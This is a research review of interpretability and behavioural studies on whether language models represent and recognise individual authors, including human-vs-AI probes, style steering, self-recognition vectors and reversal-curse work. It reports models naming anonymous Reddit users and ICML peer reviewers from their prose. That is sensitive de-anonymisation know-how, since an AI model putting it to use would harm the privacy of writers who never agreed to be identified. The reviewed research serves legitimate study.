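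The table gives the median d′ across models. The medians for the answers are calculated from the published results for each model.

| Texts | Probe | Word n-grams | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.7 | near perfect | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.7 | near perfect | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes read the activations at the last position of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the layers. Laubrock kept all texts derived from the same human original together when splitting the data, and shuffling the labels reduced the probes' performance to chance. The probes are therefore sound, but they found no information about authorship beyond what was already in the wording. Word n-grams predicted authorship at least as well. On the chat messages, a probe on the average of the input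 vectors, before any layer had processed them, also did at least as well, with a d′ of 1.5.

The probes also did not generalize from one kind of text to another. A probe trained on the newspaper segments put the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. A probe trained to recognize a human author from their essays could fail in the same way on their emails, so testing it only on essays would provide little evidence about whether the model represents the person.

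The models' answers mostly didn't use this information, and some used it in reverse. After post-training, Qwen3 scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. In the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, many nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, even though the AI messages were less formal than the students'. Laubrock suggests that the models may have an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but the data can't confirm this.

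On identical prompts, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change in d′ was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), roughly equivalent to putting 40% of pairs in the right order instead of half. The change varied a lot between comparisons. Averaged across three wordings of the prompt, it was −0.29, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording.

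The models failed partly because they associated features with the wrong labels, which could be corrected. Most improved when given 16 labelled examples in the prompt, but in all five comparisons the post-trained version still did worse than its base model.

### Where post-training changed the answers

A base model and its post-trained version start from the same weights, so the lower layers of one can be combined with the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching. Laubrock used it on OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released versions from each stage of post-training. Most of the decline happened in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

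On the textbook summaries, Apertus scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. The opposite hybrid scored −0.50. The drop after fine-tuning therefore doesn't come only from changes to the last layers, where the answer forms. But both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers itself affects the score.

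To find which part of the prompt mattered, Laubrock ran the same prompt through both versions and patched activations from one into the other. The prompt contained the text to be judged, then the question and a cue for the answer. Halfway up the network, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations for the text left it near chance, at −0.11. Giving it the base model's activations for the question and answer cue raised it to 0.41. The reverse exchange lowered the base model to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

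Below that depth, the activations for the text carried up to about half of the change in Apertus, and more in some layers, but none in OLMo 2. By the middle layers, then, fine-tuning had mainly altered how the model uses the text when it processes the question. Probes support this reading. A probe fitted to a base model worked almost as well on the post-trained version at the positions of the text, but in the upper layers at the last position, its d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average.

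Post-training can also correct a model's answers. Laubrock tested the models on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88). After fine-tuning, its answers separated them perfectly, and OLMo 2's d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36. A search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

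Laubrock tested whether such training examples matter by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. In one version the judgments had correct labels for human or AI authorship, and in another the labels were random. A third version paired the same texts with a question about their subject instead of their authorship. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

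| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other texts from the same news sources | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three sets but made them worse than chance on the chats. Yet a probe could still read authorship from the chats almost as well as in the base model, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42. Laubrock then fitted a probe to the news texts in the base model and applied it to the chats. The answers of the model trained on correct labels correlated at 0.68 with this probe's scores, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. They correlated less with the scores of two n-gram classifiers trained on the same news texts, at 0.32 and 0.43.

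This is good evidence that the fine-tuning connected the answers to a signal that was already in the activations, including where that signal was misleading. It doesn't show why the original post-training had made the models worse, since the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline. If the result holds for individual writers, a model that fails to name someone may need only a modest number of labelled examples to succeed. But the models in this study are small, and the difference between human and AI text is much coarser than the difference between two people's writing.

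### What a direct test for named authors would involve

Neither Kulumba and colleagues nor Laubrock tested whether a general-purpose generative model represents a named human author. Kulumba and colleagues' encoders match passages by the same team but never produce a name, and Laubrock's question has only two possible answers. Sarfati and colleagues used real authors and a generative model, but they used famous novels and didn't test whether the model's answers rely on the authorship information. No published experiment appears to have both identified named human authors from a model's activations on texts about new subjects and shown that the model's answers depend on that information.

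The experiment requires a model with open weights and, ideally, open training data. OLMo and Apertus have both, so a researcher could count how much of each person's writing is in the training data. The model must also be able to name some of the writers, or there is no behaviour to explain. Models the size of OLMo and Apertus may be able to name only very prolific writers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also has open weights, correctly named the reviewer for about 800 of the ICML reviews.

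The researcher would choose pairs of writers who share age, training and field, and obtain new texts from each writer on the same topics. In some pairs, both writers' work would be common in the training data, and the model could name them. In the others, both writers would be equally practised, but the model would never have seen their work. For each pair, the researcher would fit a probe on the texts about some topics and test it on the rest.

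The unknown writers are needed because a probe learns from labelled examples. It can probably tell two strangers apart by their style, so success with two known writers doesn't show that the model has stored anything about them. The useful quantity is a difference between differences:

(probe − n-grams, known writers) − (probe − n-grams, unknown writers)

Suppose, with invented figures, that probes on the activations reach a d′ of 1.9 for known pairs and 1.5 for unknown ones, while n-grams of the wording reach 1.4 and 1.3. The probes then score higher than the n-grams by 0.5 for known pairs and 0.2 for unknown ones. The 0.3 difference between those margins would be evidence that training on someone's writing makes that person easier to identify from the activations.

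That still would not show that the model connects the style to a name. To test this, the researcher could record the activations that a writer's name produces in ordinary sentences, then check whether unsigned passages by that writer move the activations in the same direction. The passages would have to avoid the writer's usual subjects, because the name also activates the model's representations of those subjects.

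Patching would test whether the model's answer depends on the authorship information in its activations. Suppose Anna and Beth are a matched pair of known writers, and the prompt gives a passage by one of them, followed by "The author of this passage is". The score is the log probability of Anna's full name minus that of Beth's. The researcher runs the prompt with Beth's passage, but replaces the activations at either the last position or the positions of the passage with those from a run with Anna's. Replacing all the activations would just reproduce the run with Anna's passage.

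We can distinguish the three views by varying the donor passage. If the model identifies people by topic and clues, activations from Anna's passage should shift the answer toward her name only when she is writing about her usual subject. If it infers only kinds of writer, a passage by an unknown person of Anna's age, training and field should shift the answer about as much as one of her own. If it represents Anna as an individual, her passages should shift the answer whatever their subject, and the stranger's should have much less effect.

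The number of writers matters more than the number of passages, because a hundred passages by one pair of writers still cover only two people. Laubrock makes a similar point about the newspaper segments, which came from only 14 articles, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Persuading dozens of well-known writers to write new texts on set topics would be slow and expensive.

Models that reason before they answer are also harder to patch, because the name may appear only after hundreds of tokens. Requiring an immediate answer would avoid this, but would largely limit the experiment to writers the model knows very well, since even Fable 5.2 seldom identified less familiar Reddit accounts when it reasoned only briefly.

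## Does changing a model's activations change the author it writes or recognises?

Researchers have steered models toward writing like a particular person, claiming a text as their own, and treating a name as familiar. The models' output changed in each case. None of these experiments tested whether steering a model's representation of a style changes whom it names as the author.

### How steering works

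The usual method needs two sets of text, A and B, that differ in the property of interest. The researcher runs both through the model, saves the activations h at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

As the model writes, the researcher adds the result back to the residual stream:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength. If it is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the model repeats itself or becomes incoherent. The vector v contains every average difference between A and B, including those the researcher didn't want. If A is one person's emails and B is another's essays, v will push the model toward emails as well as toward the person. The choice of B therefore largely determines how to interpret a successful experiment.

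### Steering toward a writer's manner

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) took a sample of someone's writing and had a model rewrite it with one aspect of the style reversed, such as literal language in place of figurative. They considered seven aspects: tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. For each aspect, they got a direction by subtracting the average activations for four rewrites from the activations for the original. For the main tests, they merged the directions for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, and chose the steering strength separately for each text.

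The directions for different aspects all pointed broadly the same way. Tran and colleagues call the part they share an "authorship backbone". Once they removed it, 60% of pairs of the remainders pointed in partly opposite directions, and the remainders averaged 63% of the length of the original vectors. To test whether the remainders affect style, they kept the backbone fixed and varied how much of the merged remainder they added. The backbone alone scored 0.267 for similarity to the target writer's style. Adding the remainder raised the score to 0.339, and reversing it lowered the score to 0.153. The remainder therefore carries information about style, and simply averaging the directions partly cancels out that information.

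The backbone is harder to interpret. Each writer's profile uses 16 generated texts, four for each of the four aspects, so every subtraction seems to start from the same human sample. Vectors that all run from one human sample to machine-written rewrites will share something whoever the writer is, including whatever separates human from machine prose. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the backbone may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. The conflicts are also less surprising than they sound, because removing the common part from a handful of vectors tends to leave remainders that point away from one another.

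The paper tests Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on three benchmarks in which the model rewrites a text in a target writer's style. The table compares the paper's method with steering along a single direction. Both scores come from encoders, and higher is better.

| Texts | Model | Style: one direction | Style: merged aspects | Meaning kept: one direction | Meaning kept: merged aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
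| Reddit comments (MUD) | Llama | 0.552 | 0.676 | 0.712 | 0.681 |
| Reddit comments (MUD) | Qwen | 0.655 | 0.678 | 0.770 | 0.821 |
| Tweets (LaMP) | Llama | 0.567 | 0.763 | 0.704 | 0.551 |
| Tweets (LaMP) | Qwen | 0.737 | 0.756 | 0.707 | 0.748 |
| Longer writing (LongLaMP) | Llama | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.788 |
| Longer writing (LongLaMP) | Qwen | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.836 | 0.863 |

The style gains are large for Llama on short texts and small everywhere else. On tweets, Llama also lost much more of the original meaning. Style scores like these are easy to inflate. Showing the model the sample and asking it to imitate the sample usually scored even higher, because the model copied the sample's wording.

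Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, controlled the subject matter more tightly. They compared a machine-learning researcher's real abstract with one that Qwen3-4B wrote for the same paper from an outline, so A and B covered the same content. They also trained one network to predict a steering vector from three of a researcher's abstracts, and another to predict an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the model's attention layers. A steering vector adds the same values to the model's activations at every token, while an adapter's effect depends on what the model is writing at that point.

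A classifier matched each generated abstract to the researcher whose known abstracts it most resembled. The table gives the percentage of abstracts matched to the intended researcher.

| Source of the abstract | 203 authors seen in training | 328 new authors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no information about the author | 31.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen, computed steering vector | 34.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen, predicted steering vector | 35.0 | 28.4 |
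| Qwen, predicted adapter | 36.5 | 31.4 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned and shown three abstracts | 49.8 | 37.5 |
| The author's real abstract | 53.2 | 41.5 |

The classifier relied mostly on content, since it identified the right author for 31% of abstracts that contained no trace of the author's prose. Among the 203 authors, steering added only seven or eight correct matches. Fine-tuning added 38, but the abstracts it produced were often repetitive. An AI judge preferred them to the real ones 38% of the time, whereas it preferred the steered models' abstracts about 90% of the time or more. When the fine-tuned model was used to write up somebody else's paper in the target author's style, the classifier picked the target 0.3% of the time, no better than chance. Either the model couldn't reproduce the style on a new subject, or the classifier couldn't detect it.

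The computed and predicted vectors produced nearly the same accuracy but were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05. If the model had a single direction for each author's style, both methods should have found roughly the same one. Several directions may lead to the same style, or both vectors may mainly have made the abstracts sound more human, which would help with any human author. Popp and colleagues say they ran no control to rule out the second explanation. A simple control would be to swap the authors' vectors, because the gain should disappear if it was specific to the person.

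Steering can make a model's text consistently distinctive without making it resemble any particular writer's. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different random vector in which 99.7% of the entries were zero. They then fed the resulting texts to an unsteered copy. A classifier reading that copy's activations identified which vector had been used with 99.1% accuracy, and with 89.3% accuracy after another program had paraphrased the text.

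Tran and colleagues and Popp and colleagues derived each author's style from writing samples. Their results show that activations can carry some of that style, at least loosely. They don't show that the model learned to link the style to the author's name during pretraining, because the method would work the same way for someone the model had never encountered. The test in which Opus 5.5 imitated Reddit users started from their usernames, but nobody could inspect or alter the model's activations. A more direct test would compute a steering vector from prompts that contain only a writer's name, subtract the vector for a similar writer, and check whether steering with the result makes the model's writing more like the first writer's real prose on unfamiliar subjects.

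### The direction for "I wrote this"

One author a chatbot might recognise is itself. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked Llama3-8b-Instruct whether it had written a given text. They then paired its own texts with human ones and compared its answers. The model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text in 52% to 66% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The base model was at chance.

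They then took 290 pairs of texts that the chat model had judged correctly and computed a vector by subtracting the model's activations for the human texts from its activations for its own texts. They removed the part of the vector that merely favoured answers such as "A", "Yes" or "me". Adding the vector around layer 16 of 32 made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them, whoever the real author was. When asked an open question about who wrote a news passage on election lawsuits, the model suggested a journalist without the vector, but replied "I think that I wrote this!" when the vector was added.

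Two further interventions suggest that the model uses this direction in its ordinary judgments. Deleting it from the activations reduced the share of texts the model claimed to have written from about half to under 30%, and had no effect on unrelated questions. Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the position of the answer. This still changed the verdict, even when the model had to pick which of two texts it had written. So the vector affects how the model reads a passage as well as which word it answers with. Of the representations found so far, it comes closest to both carrying information about authorship and being used by the model.

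But the direction may represent a kind of writer rather than a particular one. The texts that most activated it were cheerful and conversational, and those with activations most opposed to it were unpleasant or technical. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still often tell its own writing from a person's but could barely tell it from other chatbots'. The direction may represent something like "sounds like an AI assistant", as the middle view would predict.

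The base model's activations along this direction were also higher for the chat model's texts than for human ones. These activations correlated with the answer only in the chat model, and only weakly, at about 0.11 to 0.14. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to the word "I", much as labelled examples connected an existing signal to the words "AI" and "human" in Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment.

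Steering in this way changes what a model claims without making it any better at recognizing its own work. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did raise accuracy from 39–49% to 66–88% in three models with about 8 billion parameters, but their method first classifies the text from the model's activations and then edits those activations to produce the matching answer. The improvement therefore measures how much information about authorship the activations contain that the models had not been using. Ardoin and colleagues found even more such information in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear classifier on its activations separated the model's own short news summaries from human ones with an AUC of 0.99, although the probability the model assigned to the summaries did no better than chance. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that when models themselves judge who wrote a text, they often associate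 high-quality text with GPT and Claude, a bias that resembles the preference for famous names in human attribution.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models are about the next token while reading. Post-trained models were more certain when reading their own text than when reading other models' answers to the same prompts. This gap grew with model size, from about zero at 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats (0.14 to 0.58 bits) per token at 70 billion. The base model tested showed no such gap.

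In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along a direction linked to this uncertainty. Without steering, the model correctly judged whether it had written a summary for 90% of 40 summaries. Steering in one direction raised the probability it gave to having written each summary to 99%, and steering in the other lowered it to about 5%, both for its own summaries and for human ones. But when only the summary's tokens were steered, the model became less likely to claim authorship in both directions, and it never claimed to have written a human text. This is hard to reconcile with what Ackerman and Panickssery found when they steered only the text, though they used a different model and vector.

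The same paper remarks that the 70-billion-parameter model can recognize famous human authors from a few snippets, and that this ability shares several features with self-recognition, including the layers and token positions where the answer appears. If so, experiments on self-recognition would be direct evidence about how the model recognizes named authors, but the paper gives no data for the remark.

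### Features that mark a known name

A model that identifies a writer by name presumably has something stored under that name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found activations that track whether it does. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. In the basic version, an encoder computes the features f and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

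f = ReLU(W_e · h + b_e), and h ≈ W_d · f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training penalizes the network for using many features. Each feature has its own direction in W_d, so a researcher can steer the model by adding that direction to h.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched for features that were active on the last token of one group of names but not the other. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The most general features, which worked for all four types of name, were in the middle layers.

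Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and could make it decline to answer about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. These were strong interventions. The added vectors were about twice the size of the activations, while those computed by Popp and colleagues were about a third of the size of the activations. But removing the "unknown" direction from the weights also made refusals much rarer, which suggests that the model relies on it even when nothing is added. The direction works partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, so they retrieve fewer facts. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

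These features could help explain why a model names an author for one passage but declines to name one for another. They may also underlie the familiarity ratings that Desai and colleagues collected. But when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed its answer only slightly. Familiarity ratings are therefore an imperfect measure of these features.

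The four types of name did not include authors, and recognizing a name is a different task from recognizing a style. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined what names add to the activations of Phi-2, a small model. "Tesla" added the concept of alternating current and "Curie" added radioactivity, while invented names added only fragments of the names themselves. An equivalent study of authors would have to check whether a name also adds the author's habits of phrasing.

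### Measuring what the wrong author costs

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes using sparse autoencoders to measure everything a model infers about authors, without first listing the attributes it might infer. The core of the proposal has four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts by one author, X, on different topics, and record the active features.
2. Keep the features that are active across most of the texts, or average them all, so that features tied to one topic drop out or shrink. Branwen calls the result a persona.
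3. Force the model to keep this persona active, whatever it is reading or writing.
4. Have it predict text by a different author, Y, and record how much the loss rises.

Dividing the rise by the length of the text gives the rise per character. At Branwen's illustrative figure of 0.01 bits per character, the total rise for a passage of 1,000 words, or about 6,000 characters, would be 60 bits. If the forced model's predictions exactly matched how X writes, those 60 bits would be the evidence in the passage against X as its author.

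By comparison, a good predictor that had to infer which of 10,000 equally common writers wrote the text would lose at most 13.3 bits in total. The forced model can't correct itself, so it keeps losing bits with every sentence.

Using the wrong author's habits also changes a model's loss by a different amount than inferring the right author does. Suppose that Y begins 50% of replies with "Well", X begins 5% that way, and people in general 30%. When predicting whether Y's replies begin with "Well", a model has an average loss of 1.00 bit if it uses Y's rate, 1.13 bits if it uses the general rate, and 2.20 bits if it uses X's. Compared with using the general rate, inferring the author lowers the loss by 0.13 bits and forcing the wrong author raises it by 1.07 bits. To measure the value of the inference, the experiment needs another condition in which the model has an average persona in place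 of X's.

Several other things could raise the loss even if the model doesn't represent authors. The most obvious is that any large change to the activations makes predictions worse. When Popp and colleagues added their computed vectors to all 36 layers, accuracy fell to 2.5%. A fair comparison would force a persona of Y, built from Y's other texts, onto the same passage, and count only the extra loss that X's persona causes. Topic could also raise the loss, because a persona averaged over a cardiologist's posts will include cardiology. Choosing pairs of authors who write about the same things would control for this.

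The choice of autoencoder adds uncertainty. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. A persona is therefore partly a product of the autoencoder, and the measured loss would be convincing only if it stayed about the same across several autoencoders. The measured loss could also be too small, because if the persona is fixed at one layer, later layers may recompute Y from the text.

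Branwen's proposal includes a way to test whether a model represents individual writers or only kinds of writer. After forcing the wrong persona on the model, the researcher tells it facts about the real author and measures how much of the added loss they remove. Branwen expects age, sex, location and name to account for most of the added loss, and tens of thousands of subtler attributes to account for the rest. If X and Y shared every obvious attribute and the wrong persona still raised the loss, the middle view would be hard to defend.

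The loss alone can't show whether the model links a persona to a name, since the personas are built from writing samples. But Branwen also suggests questioning the model while the persona is active, for example by asking where it is from. If the model gave the writer's real name under a persona built from unsigned texts on unfamiliar subjects, that would be strong evidence that it links the writer's style to their name.

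No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure, but two have each done something close to half of it. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged the sparse features of a user's past texts and added the result to Llama-3-8B's activations as it wrote, together with vectors for particular types of request. On one benchmark, word overlap with the user's own text was 0.155 without personalization, 0.187 with the full method, and 0.162 when the averaged features were left out. Shared words can reflect favourite subjects as well as style. Nothing is subtracted from the average, so it also retains whatever is common to all users' texts. The researchers did not apply one user's features to another user's text and measure the loss.

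G. measured something like the second half, using invented characters and prompts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question as a pirate captain, a drill sergeant or a noir detective, then reread the answer under a prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant. Its average surprise over the first 20 or so tokens was two to three times as high as under the original character prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the 80th token. The model could adjust as it read, which Branwen's forced persona would prevent. A pirate captain is also much easier to tell from an assistant than one blogger is from another.

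## How training ties a style to a name, and whether the training text can be traced

The steering experiments took each writer's style from samples, so they don't explain how a model could learn to connect a style with a name during pretraining. It most likely learns this from text that includes the writer's name, such as news articles with bylines, forum posts with usernames, and letters with signatures. The model learns to predict these names in the same way as the prose around them, so it can learn a person's name and writing habits together.

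### Whether the name or the text comes first

A model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the position of the name determines what the model is trained to do. When an article follows a byline, every word of it trains the model to predict prose from a name. A signature at the end trains the model to predict a name from a whole text, which is what recognizing an author requires. In forum threads where a username appears above each comment, the text just before the username is usually someone else's comment, so predicting the username mainly teaches the model who tends to reply to whom.

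In theory, practice in one direction is enough for both. By Bayes' theorem,

P(name | text) ∝ P(name) · P(text | name)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A model that could predict everyone's prose from their names would contain all the information it takes to recognize them. To extract it, somebody could put each candidate's name in front of the text in turn and see which name gives the lowest loss, with an allowance for how common each name is. For the public list of ICML reviewers, that would take 3,672 runs.

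Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, did something very similar for eight novelists, but used a separate model for each author instead of a name. They trained a small GPT-2-type model from scratch on 643,041 tokens by each author, holding back one book per author, then measured every model's loss on every held-out book. In all ten repetitions, which used different samples, each held-out book had the lowest loss under the model trained on its own author.

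They also tested a book of disputed authorship, the 15th in the *Oz* series. It first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name, but scholars now credit Ruth Plumly Thompson. The model trained on Thompson's *Oz* books predicted it better than the one trained on Baum's. Each model also did better on a non-*Oz* book by its own author, so the result doesn't depend only on the setting.

To find out what the models had learned, Stropkay and colleagues retrained them on altered texts. Models that saw only content words reliably distinguished their own author from the others for six of the eight authors. That number fell to five with only function words and to three with only parts of speech. The models had therefore learned a mixture of vocabulary, subject matter and grammar, and sentence structure alone contributed little.

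These models learned an author's habits without using names, which appeared only in the researchers' labels for the models. But each model had to learn only one writer, and the tests used whole books. A general model has to learn millions of writers with one set of weights, and a peer review is often less than a hundredth as long as a novel.

A general model that answers "Who wrote this?" also has to get from the passage to the name without running the text once for each candidate author. What it learned about going from a name to a passage may not help.

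### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on a fact in one order often cannot use it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after. They trained the model on 30 paraphrases of each fact, then tested it with new questions in both orders.

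| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

If the name came before the description in training, prompting the model with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help, and neither did a much larger dataset. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they store in their weights. Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

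If writing style behaved like these facts, a model could imitate a columnist whose name always appeared above the text but couldn't identify the columnist from the writing. The analogy is loose because each invented fact fits in a sentence, whereas a columnist's habits recur across hundreds of articles. The name also seldom appears only before the writing, since other people quote the columnist and then give the name, and a short biography may follow the article.

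Obscure writers get less of this variety. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because a few things come up very often in text and most rarely do. It proposes training on every text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%.

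In newer models, the reversal curse is much weaker and looks like a difficulty with recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to that point. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the source's order and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the models. So the models had usually learned the connection in both directions but couldn't always produce the answer unaided.

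Difficulty with recall may also be part of the reason why Fable 5.2 named more ICML reviewers when it could choose from a list.

Opus 5.5 both imitated the Reddit users and judged the imitations, so that experiment can't detect a reversal curse for style. If Opus 5.5 had learned to write like someone without learning to recognize their writing, it would have failed to recognize even a perfect imitation. A separate classifier trained on each user's real comments could detect this.

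### Labelling the source of a text

Some researchers have deliberately attached labels to training text, which gives an idea of what bylines might do. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to cite the document where it learned a fact. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about invented people, giving each document its own identifier. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with a citation, and tested it on the other half.

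The model cited documents poorly when each document's identifier appeared only once, at the start or end. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model cited the right document for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the full document, while the test supplies only one fact.

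The model also had to see several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. A prolific writer's name has this kind of variety because it appears beside many different texts, while a name on a single essay gives the model much less to learn from. But this is an inference from facts to style, and the experiment had no individual writing styles because templates generated all the sentences.

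In the same study, the model answered questions much less accurately when the identifier came at the start of the training text, perhaps because it had come to depend on seeing the identifier. By the same reasoning, a model that sees a byline has less need to infer the writer from the prose.

Metadata conditioning deliberately places a label for the source at the start of training documents. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the website's name precedes each document for the first 90% of training, and the loss covers only the document. The model is therefore trained to predict text from its source, but never to predict the source from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied the method with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* and found that it improved performance when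 the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the hidden source.

Training labels can also change what a model's activations contain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that more detailed labels in training led models to represent topics better, even when the label was blank at test time. None of these studies used individual writers' names as labels, so it is still unknown whether a byline has the same effect on style.

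### Accuracy and exposure

If models learn to link a style to a name from text that person wrote, they should be better at recognizing people who have written more. Desai and colleagues tested this on Reddit by counting each user's posts and comments in the same forum from June 2025 to May 2026. The table gives the percentage of new comments for which each model named the right account.

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
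|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13 | 7 |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33 | 18 |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54 | 29 |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69 | 36 |

For fiction, they used the number of ratings that an author's books had received on Goodreads, a website for readers.

| Goodreads ratings | Stories tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| Under 100 | 39 | 18 | 3 |
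| 100–999 | 34 | 24 | 9 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Over 10,000 | 34 | 100 | 91 |

Both tables show a steep rise, but they measure different things. Goodreads ratings count readers, and a novelist with many readers is also the subject of reviews, interviews and encyclopedia articles. A model could learn the novelist's recurring themes, and even a description of the prose, from that material without training on any of the novels. It could then identify who wrote a new story much as it identifies the nurse. Fame brings more text both by and about a writer, so a correlation with fame can't show which of the two matters.

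Reddit is a better test, because hardly anyone writes about ordinary Reddit users. A model must learn about them mostly from their own comments and the replies. The rise from 2% to 69% is therefore good evidence that models learn to recognize people from their own writing. It doesn't show that models learn style, since someone who comments 500 times in a forum also reveals their favourite subjects. Guessing a frequent commenter is also more likely to be right, whatever the comment says.

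Desai and colleagues looked for traces of the ICML reviewers in Dolma, an open collection of training text containing 2.6 trillion tokens. They counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major machine-learning conference. This count correlated at 0.31 with the share of the reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. The reviewer's numbers of published papers and citations correlated more weakly with that share, at 0.13 and 0.11.

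This is weak evidence that mentions of a person matter more than the person's own writing, because the count doesn't separate the two. It includes the person's name at the top of their own papers as well as in committee lists and other people's bibliographies. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much someone has written, because most papers have several authors and one of them may have done nearly all the writing. Common names add noise, and Dolma may differ a good deal from the data Anthropic used.

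#### Familiarity ratings

A model's own rating of how familiar someone was, from 0 to 3, best predicted whether it could identify them. For predicting which Reddit accounts Opus 5.5 identified, its rating had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the user's activity. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17–56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

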